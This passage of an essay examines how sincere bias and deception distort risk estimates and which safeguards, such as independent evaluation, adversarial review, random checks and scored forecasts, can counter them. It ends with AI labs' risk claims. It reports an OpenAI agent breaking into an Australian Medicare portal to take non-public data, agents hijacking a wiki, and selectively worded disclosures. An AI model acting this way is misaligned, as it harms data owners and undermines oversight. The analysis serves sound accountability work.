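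The same researchers found similar effects in further experiments published in 2011. But disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest were more likely to turn it down, and then gave less biased advice. An outside evaluator might likewise refuse a company's shares if she had to announce that she owned them. The company's own engineers can't give up their stake so easily, so their disclosure is mainly useful for showing others that a separate judgment is needed.

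### Shared outlook and scarce expertise

An evaluator with no financial tie to the company may still think like its engineers. She may have trained in the same department, learned the same test methods and picked up the same assumptions about which dangers are realistic. If the whole field underestimates a type of accident, she will too, and hiring five more evaluators from the same background would only make the wrong figure look more certain. Two possible responses are to appoint critics to attack the claim and to include people from neighbouring fields.

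Removing one stake can also introduce another. If the public blames an evaluator for every accident involving a product she approved, but never for delaying a useful one, she has a reason to rate the risk too high. Her error would be the opposite of the team's and could be just as sincere.

Evaluators are easiest to keep independent when many people can do the work. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use. For a new technology, the few people who can interpret the tests may all work for the developers, have worked for them, or hope to. A strict independence rule could then leave the judgment to people who don't understand the product. Duflo and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time, and suggest assigning auditors for longer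 than a year. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to become attached to the client.

### Reviewers who can be overruled

Many companies assign the review to a separate internal department. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group, which advised its audit teams on difficult accounting questions. One of its members, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions. The partners who handled the Enron account could overrule the group, and they accepted accounting that Bass had opposed. Some memos in the audit files wrongly recorded that he had agreed. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off questions about Enron, which filed for bankruptcy that December.

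Bass seems to have judged the transactions well. Andersen had partly separated the judgment from the stake, but partners who depended on Enron's fees still made the decision, and Enron had enough influence to have Bass removed. An internal reviewer needs protection from the people she obstructs, and the power to stop a decision or at least to put her objection before someone outside the business unit.

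### A tested party that cheats

Even a fully independent evaluator can go wrong if the party she judges controls what she sees. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Laboratories with no stake in the result would still have passed these cars, because they accurately measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory.

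The plants in Gujarat could cheat more simply, because they knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters or ease off the boilers that day. The unannounced repeat readings made this much harder. Researchers at West Virginia University took a similar approach with diesel cars, fitting them with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed far higher emissions than the official tests had.

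That still did not show that anyone had cheated. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems caused the difference. It admitted to using the software in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

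## Adversarial review

Even a laboratory with no stake in Volkswagen's diesels had no reason to look beyond the official test. A reviewer assigned to prove the emissions figures wrong might have started by testing the cars on the road.

An adversarial reviewer starts from someone else's risk estimate and looks for what would make it false, whereas an independent evaluator assesses how large the risk is. One person can do both jobs, but a reviewer can be adversarial without being independent, as when a company orders an engineer who owns its shares to attack a colleague's estimate. An outsider with no stake, meanwhile, may read the same estimate without much suspicion.

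### Looking where the team did not

Suppose the product team runs 100 tests and sees ten serious faults, which supports the 10% estimate. A thorough inspection of the test rig would find a problem in 60% of runs, whether or not the product failed. The team inspects the rig only after a fault. It finds a problem in six of those ten runs and discards them, which leaves four faults in 94 runs, or about 4%.

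A reviewer who checked the team's reasons for discarding the six runs would find them sound. But a critic who wanted to discredit the 4% figure, even one no more skilled or honest than the team, would inspect the 90 successful runs, which nobody had checked, and find the same rig problems in 54 of them. Excluding those leaves four faults in 40 runs, which brings the rate back to 10%.

People can do some adversarial review of their own claims. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiffs and defendants in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Everyone read the same 27 pages and predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for a close guess. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, and delay cost both sides legal fees. Before negotiating, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs had to list the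 weaknesses in their own case.

In pairs that had not listed weaknesses, plaintiffs expected $21,783 more from the judge than defendants did, and 35% failed to settle. In pairs that had, the difference was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 4% failed to settle. Knowing about the bias does not seem to help on its own. In earlier research by two of the same researchers, telling people about it changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled.

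Babcock and colleagues compared the two sides' predictions with each other, not with the judge's award of $30,560, so the students may have agreed more without being much more accurate. Nobody else saw the students' lists, so they risked nothing by being candid. An engineer whose list might reach the directors or a court risks more, and she can list only the weaknesses that occur to her. These are both reasons to have somebody else list the weaknesses.

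### Real and role-played dissent

Organisations often create a critic by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whether or not she agrees with it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well as sincere disagreement. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of the role with a person who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did.

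Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of sincerity. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed with her. In some groups, a fourth person argued for high compensation. Participants believed either that he meant it or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both cases, so any difference in what participants thought afterwards had to come from their belief about the speaker. Nemeth has reported that role-played dissent can lead people to think up more support for the view they already hold. Her explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

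Some kinds of staged dissent may work better than others. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, a debate between opposing plans. Both methods were staged, so this doesn't contradict Nemeth's finding about real dissenters.

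Nemeth's experiments measured how well the listeners thought, but a critic is also useful for finding problems in the evidence. The problems with the 54 doubtful test runs are the same whether the person who found them fears the product or was chosen by lot to criticize it. Sincerity probably matters most when an objection rests on judgment and the team can easily dismiss it. For that kind of objection, an engineer who already believes the risk is 10% is a better choice than a colleague who agrees with the team and is playing the role of critic.

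### Expecting a challenge

A review can change a team's thinking before the critic has read anything, because people prepare for questions, but this preparation does not always help. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms don't improve judgment. Even a respected audience whose views are hard to guess helps only if people already expect to face it when they commit themselves to a view. They must also believe that the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy, according to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of this work, as relayed in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*.

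Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, showed that timing matters in an experiment with 325 people. They asked participants for their views on four political questions, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to a stranger whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. About half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the rest afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 meant seeing only one side of the question and 3 meant recognising at least two.

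Expecting to face a stranger of unknown views raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05, which is still low, among people who wrote before taking a position. It lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39 among people who had already taken one, and Tetlock and colleagues concluded that this second group was busy justifying itself. People who wrote before taking a position and knew the stranger's politics moved their stated opinions towards his. The experiment can't show whether anyone became more accurate, because questions like capital punishment have no agreed answer.

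Professionals also respond to what an audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

The product team should therefore learn about the review before it settles on an estimate. If the critic arrives after the company has announced 1%, the members will probably spend their effort defending that figure. But the team knows an appointed critic's position in advance, because her job is to object, so it can rehearse rebuttals instead of examining its own reasoning. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by Tetlock, describes an arrangement called multiple advocacy, in which advocates hold a balanced debate before a leader who keeps his own views hidden.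 The critic's opinion can then be obvious, because the team also answers to a leader whose views it doesn't know.

### The critic's own bias

People who argue a case tend to start believing it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted to suit their side, and they became more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

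This makes role-playing look a little better, since an appointed critic may become sincere, but she may also become as biased as the team. In the rig example, she might throw out the 54 doubtful successes but keep all ten faults, including the six from runs with rig problems. She would then count ten faults in 46 runs and put the risk at 22%.

A critic can also raise a risk estimate without adding any information. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at recognising which countries are developing nuclear weapons but demand different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. The one who demands the least evidence misses few weapons programmes but wrongly accuses many countries. Pressure from superiors can change how much evidence forecasters demand without making them better at recognising which countries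 have programmes. Likewise, a critic who objects to every risk claim will catch the dangerous products but also hold up many safe ones.

Someone other than the team and the critic therefore has to decide. Splitting the difference between 4% and 22% would give 13%, but it would reward whichever side exaggerated more. The decider would do better to apply one rule to all the runs. Keeping every run gives ten faults in 100, and dropping every run with a rig problem gives four in 40. Both rates are 10%.

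The reviewer should also read the evidence before she has any reason to favour an answer. In another earlier experiment, Babcock and colleagues found no self-serving bias among people who read the case before learning whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant. Who appoints and pays the reviewer also matters, as it does for any evaluator.

### Red teams, safety cases and adversarial collaboration

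A red team attacks a system or plan as an opponent would. One successful attack disproves a claim that the system can't fail, but an unsuccessful attempt is harder to interpret. If the system fails in 10% of trials, a red team that ran 20 independent trials would see no failures about 12% of the time. Red teams also choose unusually harsh conditions, so the number of failures they find is a poor guide to how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

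A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, which lets an appointed challenger question every step. But the developer writes the case to persuade, so a selective search for evidence may have shaped it before the challenger reads it.

In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. The team and its critic could decide before the first run which rig problems would cancel a result, and inspect the rig for every run. Neither could then discard a run because its result was inconvenient.

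Daniel Kahneman promoted this method in psychology and used it to settle a dispute with Matthew Killingsworth. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In a joint paper in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, they concluded that the plateau existed only among the least happy people. Data could answer their question, but a team and a critic who disagree about a rare disaster can't run repeated trials to see how often it happens, so they may have to settle for testing its likely causes.

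| | Who takes part | What they see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red team** | Attackers from inside or outside the company | The system, with whatever access and documents the company allows | Usually the managers who commissioned the attack |
| **Safety case with a challenger** | The developer and an appointed critic | The written argument and its supporting evidence | A regulator or a safety board |
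| **Adversarial collaboration** | People who already disagree, often with a neutral arbiter | The same data, from a test they designed together | Both sides, under rules they set before the test |

Adversarial collaboration is the most direct remedy for selective judgment, because both sides choose the rules before they know which side the results will favour. But it depends on good faith, because a company that intends to deceive can agree to a fair test and then falsify the data.

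### When the team hides evidence

People who think they are being fair have little reason to hide how they reached an estimate, so a critic can often find their bias in the records. A liar, however, can edit the records before the critic sees them. Suppose the rig works perfectly this time, but before the review the team deletes nine of the ten recorded faults. The critic receives 91 results, including one fault. She can check every result without finding a mistake, and the results support a risk estimate of about 1%.

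Her suspicion can still help, because she may notice gaps in the test numbers, ask the technicians how many runs they remember, or insist on testing the product herself. A red team with access to the real system depends less on the company's honesty than a challenger who reads only a safety case, although Volkswagen deceived people who tested real cars. If the company's team refuses her requests, she can object, but she can't see the missing runs unless somebody has the legal power to demand the original logs.

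An unsuccessful search can even help a lying company. The company can truthfully announce that hostile experts examined the product and found nothing, and leave out what it kept from them. The experts could make this harder by publishing a list of everything they asked for and did not receive.

### Objections that change nothing

Even an honest company can appoint a critic and then ignore her. Experimental psychologists have emphasised the benefits of holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment, though *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes blind spots in that research. Tetlock and Mellers describe the fear that such accountability will become a ritual, with "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour that deflect outside questions. Reviewers intimidated by dogmatic superiors may also miss errors.

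The alternative is to judge critics by whether they turn out to be right, but a warning that persuades the team to repair the product can seem unnecessary because no accident follows. Tetlock and Mellers nevertheless argue that some reward for accuracy could compensate dissenters for the damage that unpopular opinions do to their careers. Such rewards work better for frequent forecasts than for rare accidents, where they might come decades late or never. A company could get faster results by planting known errors in a practice file and counting how many the critic finds.

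Even a skilled critic needs others to act on her findings, as Carl Bass's experience at Andersen showed. Moore and colleagues suggested that the best answer to a conflict of interest may be to create opposing interests that force professionals to criticise their own work. A company could forbid the product's launch until the team had answered each objection in writing and someone outside the team had accepted the answers. But a company that feared lawsuits might ask critics to raise their objections aloud, leaving no record of which ones the team had answered.

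## Choosing safeguards when motives are mixed or unknown

The weakest of the five steps in the argument for matching safeguards to distortions is the fifth, which assumes that regulators, courts and boards know well enough which distortion dominates. If a company keeps no record of its critics' objections, for example, a regulator can't tell whether the company had something to hide or honestly thought the objections were trivial.

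Asking experts why they were wrong does little to show whether they were lying or sincerely biased. Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, observes that when researchers asked forecasters why forecasts had been wrong, the forecasters did not name optimism as a main cause. He adds that their optimism could be unconscious. But forecasters who lied would also blame something else. An expert's incentives don't settle the question either, since the same stake can motivate a lie or bias a sincere belief. Often the error can't be put down to deception or bias alone, because one turns into the other or several people contribute to it.

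### Bias that becomes a cover-up

The auditor imagined by Moore and colleagues, who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year and is hiding violations by the fourth, starts out sincere and ends up deceiving. The product team could do the same. In this invented example, the evidence supports a risk of 10% throughout, and the company publishes a figure of 4% every year:

| Year | Team believes | Company publishes | Belief error | Reporting gap |
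|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 6 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 7% | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 8% | 4% | 2 points | 4 points |

The published figure is always six points too low, but the cause changes from pure bias to mostly deception. If a regulator correctly diagnosed bias in the first year and relied on the team to give its records to an outside evaluator, by the fourth year the regulator would be trusting people who had something to hide.

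Penalties can also make it harder to stop understating a risk. By the third year, an engineer who wants to publish 7% has to explain why the team said 4% last year when it believed 5%. If the explanation could lead to prosecution, she has a reason to publish 4% again. Leniency for people who correct themselves quickly would make it easier to be honest in the second year, when the gap between the published and believed figures is still small.

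Moore and colleagues suggest making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, because a new firm has no earlier decisions to defend. A company could similarly give each year's risk estimate to a different team. This would help whether the previous team was biased or lying, as long as the new one could see the original test results.

### A figure that falls at every level

Suppose the engineers put the risk at 4%, and their estimate passes through four summaries before it reaches the public. Each summary's writer lowers the figure by 30% to allow for what he considers excessive caution among the people below him. The estimate falls from 4% to 2.8%, 2%, 1.4% and finally about 1%.

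Each author may sincerely believe his figure or may know that it is a little low. Either way, a prosecutor won't find anyone who believed 4% and said 1%. The largest single reduction was 1.2 percentage points, and the author who made it could plausibly call it a matter of judgment.

Passing a figure upwards can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) repeats a story that a planner told the transport researcher Martin Wachs. The planner had reluctantly raised a project's passenger forecast and lowered its cost estimate, more than once, to satisfy a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and attracted fewer passengers than the published estimates, the politician told the press that he had to rely on his staff's forecasts. The documents in such a case might show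 only that the planner changed the numbers and the politician used them.

One remedy is to require anyone who publishes a risk claim to attach the testers' estimate, in the testers' own words. The public could then see that 4% had become 1%, without anyone having to establish what each of the four authors believed. People can also deliberately avoid learning the original figure, like a director who asks his staff not to send him the test logs.

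### Self-deception that helps people deceive

Sincere bias may help people deceive others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves partly because it makes them better at deceiving others. Someone who believes a false claim shows no nervousness when making it and doesn't have to keep the truth in mind as well. If others later find out that the claim was false, they are likely to punish her less than they would a liar.

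Critics questioned whether liars need self-deception to help them avoid detection, since people in experiments are only slightly better than chance at recognising lies. Von Hippel and Trivers thought such experiments understate people's ability, because most involve strangers telling unimportant lies to listeners who can't question them. Another objection is that their definition of self-deception is too broad. An engineer who stops looking for evidence once she likes the answer has a biased belief, but she may never have known the truth she is supposedly hiding from herself.

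An experiment in Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele's 2019 paper *Deception and self-deception* supports part of the theory. The researchers told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well on a test. These participants privately became more overconfident than the rest, and higher confidence made people more persuasive. The experiment suggests that people's beliefs can shift when they have something to gain by persuading others, but it can't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose.

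If so, a penalty for knowing falsehood could lead a team that believes the risk is 4% but reports 1% to talk itself into believing 1%, rather than report 4%. That would close the gap between what the team believes and what it reports, but the public would still hear 1%. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on penalties alone, even against people who are clearly lying.

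### Safeguards that help or hinder each other

A regulator who can't diagnose the distortion could simply use safeguards against both. How well this works depends on how the safeguards affect each other. Suppose an evaluator who sees only the records that the team selects puts the risk at 6%, while one who sees all of them puts it at 10%. Suppose also that a penalty for concealment makes the team hand over its records and report what it believes. The public would then hear these figures:

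| | No penalty for concealment | Penalty for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| **No evaluator** | 1% | 4% |
| **Evaluator** | 6% | 10% |

The penalty alone raises the figure by three points, and the evaluator alone raises it by five. Together they raise it by nine, because the penalty also improves the evidence that the evaluator sees. Some of the benefit of punishing concealment therefore comes from correcting sincere bias, even though the threat of punishment doesn't change a biased person's beliefs.

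The result could be very different if the law punished every estimate that turned out too low. An honest engineer can't be sure her estimate is right, so she would have a reason to record fewer doubts, as some companies already do for fear of lawsuits. If the evaluator then had to work from thinner records, she might reach only 5%, which is worse than the 6% she would have reached with no penalty. Engineers might also protect themselves by calling every product dangerous.

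Flyvbjerg would consider lawsuits and prison terms for the worst forecasts. These penalties are less likely to silence honest forecasters if they apply to what people did with the evidence, such as deleting or inventing a test result, rather than to how wrong their forecast was. This is because engineers know whether they have deleted a result, even when they don't know whether their estimate will prove wrong.

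### An aviation rule that sorts by intent

A long-standing rule in American aviation protects people who admit mistakes but not people who break the rules on purpose. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

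The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before adding a report to the database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

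The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, such as from a radar recording. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.
- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
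- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The scheme seldom requires anyone to judge a pilot's motives. NASA can learn from a report without knowing them, and the FAA has to judge intent only when it discovers a violation independently and the pilot claims protection. A pilot who deliberately broke a rule has less to gain from reporting it, but might still report it as a mistake.

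"Inadvertent" is also narrower than "sincere". In *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982), a federal appeals court refused the protection to an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming, because he had been reckless. The court compared a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup with one who sets the cup down on the edge of a table. The second person may not want a spill, but he chose where to put the cup. By the same reasoning, an engineer who never thought of inspecting the rig after good results acted inadvertently, but one who considered it and decided not to bother did not, even if she honestly believed that the product was safe.

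Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, so the protection seems enough for many people to come forward. The number of accidents the reports have prevented is much harder to estimate. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how common an error is, and aviation has become safer for many other reasons.

A similar rule for risk claims would help the engineer in the second year of the slide, who has just realised that last year's figure was too low. It would help a team that is still sincerely biased less, because the team may never realise that it has anything to report, whereas a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude usually finds out soon afterwards.

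### Forecasts from past cases

Reference class forecasting can be used without knowing whether an expert is being deceptive or is sincerely biased. Park (2021) explains in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

The British government made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003. A year later, Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* gave transport planners standard percentages, called uplifts, to add to their cost estimates. The uplift was larger if the funder would accept less risk of an overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the uplift for roads at 15% if the funder accepted a 50% risk and 32% if it accepted only a 20% risk. For rail, the uplift at a 50% risk was 40%.

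An official can add the uplift without knowing whether past planners were optimistic or dishonest, because their overruns reflect both. But the method's two best-known advocates disagreed about how well it deals with dishonesty. According to Park, Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should also reduce deliberate distortion, as long as independent agencies carried out the check.

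Kahneman's condition matters because the uplift corrects for the average distortion in past estimates, so planners can defeat it by distorting new ones more. A planner who honestly estimates £100 million, and knows that officials will add 15%, can submit £87 million and still get a budget of about £100 million. Someone independent has to check the original estimate, or the planners need a reason not to lower it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a British rule that provided such a reason. Each project received a risk allowance equal to half its uplift. Local authorities had to pay at least half of any cost increase within that allowance, and all of any increase beyond it.

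The method also depends on a good record of past cases. The original rail uplift came from 46 projects, only three of them British. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) used 355 rail projects, and the uplift at a 50% risk fell from 40% to 19%. That reduces the uplift on a £100 million railway by £21 million. According to the report, fewer than 20 past projects are too few for a proper forecast.

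Its figures for computer projects show why a forecaster needs the whole distribution. The typical project among more than 5,000 finished on budget, so the uplift at a 50% risk was zero. But the average overrun was 42%, because some projects went far over budget. A safety regulator who looked only at typical outcomes would likewise conclude that most products cause no serious accidents, and would miss the rare ones that do.

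The consultancy that wrote the 2020 report owns much of the data, including a database that Flyvbjerg built up, so it had a stake in the method's reputation. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had warned in 2018 that consultancies sometimes find what their clients want to see. In the report's favour, most of its transport data had already appeared in peer-reviewed research.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui reject the method's premise. They blame overruns on complexity and changes in project scope, and think that adding a lump sum based on other projects is far too simple. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that planners know scope changes are common but keep allowing too little for them. They added that honest errors should produce about as many high estimates as low ones, whereas low estimates are more common in the data. That is a good argument against purely random mistakes as the cause,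 but either optimism or lying could produce the same pattern.

Countries may also differ. Chapman found that Swedish transport projects were typically close to budget, with a usual overrun of 2.7% for roads, and questioned whether optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. If the road figure is right, a 15% uplift would make Swedish road budgets too large.

### Whether the uplifts worked

Park examined 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. They exceeded their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier study for the Treasury. The method was supposed to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of them did.

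The improvement from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates what the uplifts achieved. The government no longer had the records of the older projects, so Park relied on the Treasury study, which covered 50 large public projects. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects planned without reference class forecasting, and these overran by only 8% on average.

The American projects had more generous budgets, which were meant to be sufficient 70% of the time. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the same standard, the British projects came in about 5% under budget on average and the American ones 8% over. This difference of about 12 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of the uplifts than the 33-point fall in Britain. The difference for roads alone was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 62% success rate is weak evidence that the method beat its target.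 If each of the 39 projects had an even chance of staying within budget, at least 24 would do so about one time in ten.

Park measured overruns against budgets that already included the uplift, so the results suggest that budgets became more realistic, not that projects became cheaper or planners more honest. In the 2020 report, British road projects typically overran the planners' original estimates, before any uplift, by 18%. This is no better than the 15% officials assumed in 2004. But the report's data include many older projects, so recent planners may have done better.

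Individual projects can also be far from the average. One British project in Park's study cost 58% less than its budget, and another cost 176% more. A reference class can correct for the general tendency to underestimate costs, but it doesn't show which project is about to go badly wrong. In a rail study for the Department for Transport, researchers recommended using uplifts mainly early in a project and later replacing them with a detailed assessment of the project's own risks.

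Planners can also abandon reference class forecasting. According to Flyvbjerg and his 2018 co-authors, those in charge of Edinburgh's tram line started with a reference class forecast, then returned to conventional estimates. The tram's cost exceeded even the original forecast. That forecast was meant to have a one-in-five chance of being too low, so one overrun doesn't discredit it. But the decision to drop it shows why planners shouldn't control how their own estimates are corrected.

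### Random checks and scored forecasts

Random checks also work when the motive is unknown, as the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat did. Suppose the team's rig automatically logs all 100 test runs, and the team deletes nine faults from the list it gives the regulator. If the regulator picks 20 runs at random from the log and looks for them on the list, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. If the team had instead left out six runs because it sincerely believed the rig had caused problems, she would have about a 75% chance. In both cases she can demand the full results before she knows why any are missing. But she needs a log that the team can't edit, and a random check won't reveal a test that the team never ran.

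A third approach is to score forecasts against what happens. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true risk is *p* and the team reports *r*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *r*)²

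The first term reflects chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the square of the total shortfall, so it includes both the belief error and the reporting gap. When the true risk is 10%, a report of 1% adds 0.0081 to the expected score, and a candid but biased report of 4% adds 0.0036. The team gets its best expected score by reporting 10%, and the scorer doesn't need to know what the team believed.

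Scoring a single forecast of a rare accident reveals very little, because if no accident happens, the team that said 1% scores better than an evaluator who correctly said 10%. With 50 similar products, the evaluator would expect five accidents. If the team's 1% were right, the chance of five or more would be below one in a thousand. Scoring can therefore expose a large understatement of risk, but only after many products have been in use.

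Scoring penalties also can't easily offset a large financial stake. An engineer who believes a risk is 4% but reports 1% expects to worsen her Brier score by only 0.0009. If the lower report earns her $100,000, her employer would have to fine her more than $111 million per point of Brier score to make honest reporting more profitable. Scores are more useful for deciding whose estimates to trust than for setting fines.

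Companies can check a team's forecasts sooner by asking about more common events, such as faults in the next 100 test runs or near misses in the first month of use. If the team predicts four faults and the rig records eleven, the directors have a reason to doubt its other estimates before anyone is hurt. The directors still have to judge how often a fault would lead to a serious accident, and a team that predicts faults well may be wrong about that.

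## What AI labs claim about risk and how each claim can go wrong

AI developers are in much the same position as those directors. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they have to judge how often misbehaviour would end in disaster. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish both the counts and the judgments, along with predictions about future models and promises about their own conduct. Their risk claims can be sorted into four kinds, which differ in how easily somebody could expose a lie:

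| Kind of claim | Could someone prove a lie? | Room for sincere bias | When the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** what happened, and when the company knew | Often, from dated records | Little, except in choosing what to mention | When an outsider sees the records |
| **Judgment:** the risk is "low" | Only with evidence of a different private belief | A great deal | Perhaps never |
| **Forecast:** models will soon reach a certain level | Rarely, unless the forecaster already had the results | Considerable | Within months or years, if the forecast has a deadline |
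| **Commitment:** the company will hold back if a model is unsafe | Only with evidence that it never meant to | Considerable, because people misjudge their own resolve | When keeping the promise becomes expensive |

### A fact: the breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent did not have the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

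OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal. Staff there noticed the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

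Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the whole delay in its headline. For about the first eight weeks, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but its security team knew for at least the last 29 days. If the company had claimed in September that it had only just found out, the August record would have contradicted that claim.

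The team may have spent those weeks working out what the agent had reached, and a delay is not a false statement. However, on 1 September OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), a long post about the safety of its next model. *Path to Astra* discusses an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but does not mention the Australian portal. The authors may not have heard about the portal, or may have wanted to warn the agency before telling the public. Internal emails could probably show which, because they would show who had read the security team's record and when.

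OpenAI also described the incident differently to different audiences. It told Services Australia by email that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file on the server". Two weeks later, in a public statement quoted by Novaknown, OpenAI listed only the information accessed, "aggregate health statistics and internal file names". Both descriptions can be true, but anyone who saw only the second could conclude that the agent had read files without writing any. Novaknown called Albanese's allegation that the agent had written files the "least independently supported" part of the story.

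If OpenAI intended that impression, the statement was a palter. OpenAI had already told the government about the file, which makes a plan to hide it less likely, and it said its review was continuing. Engineers who knew the small test file was harmless may also have sincerely thought it too trivial to mention.

Sometimes the public learns about an incident only because insiders talk. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

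### A judgment: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic regularly publishes estimates of how likely its models are to cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In February 2026, it argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July, it still described the risk as "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Three weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

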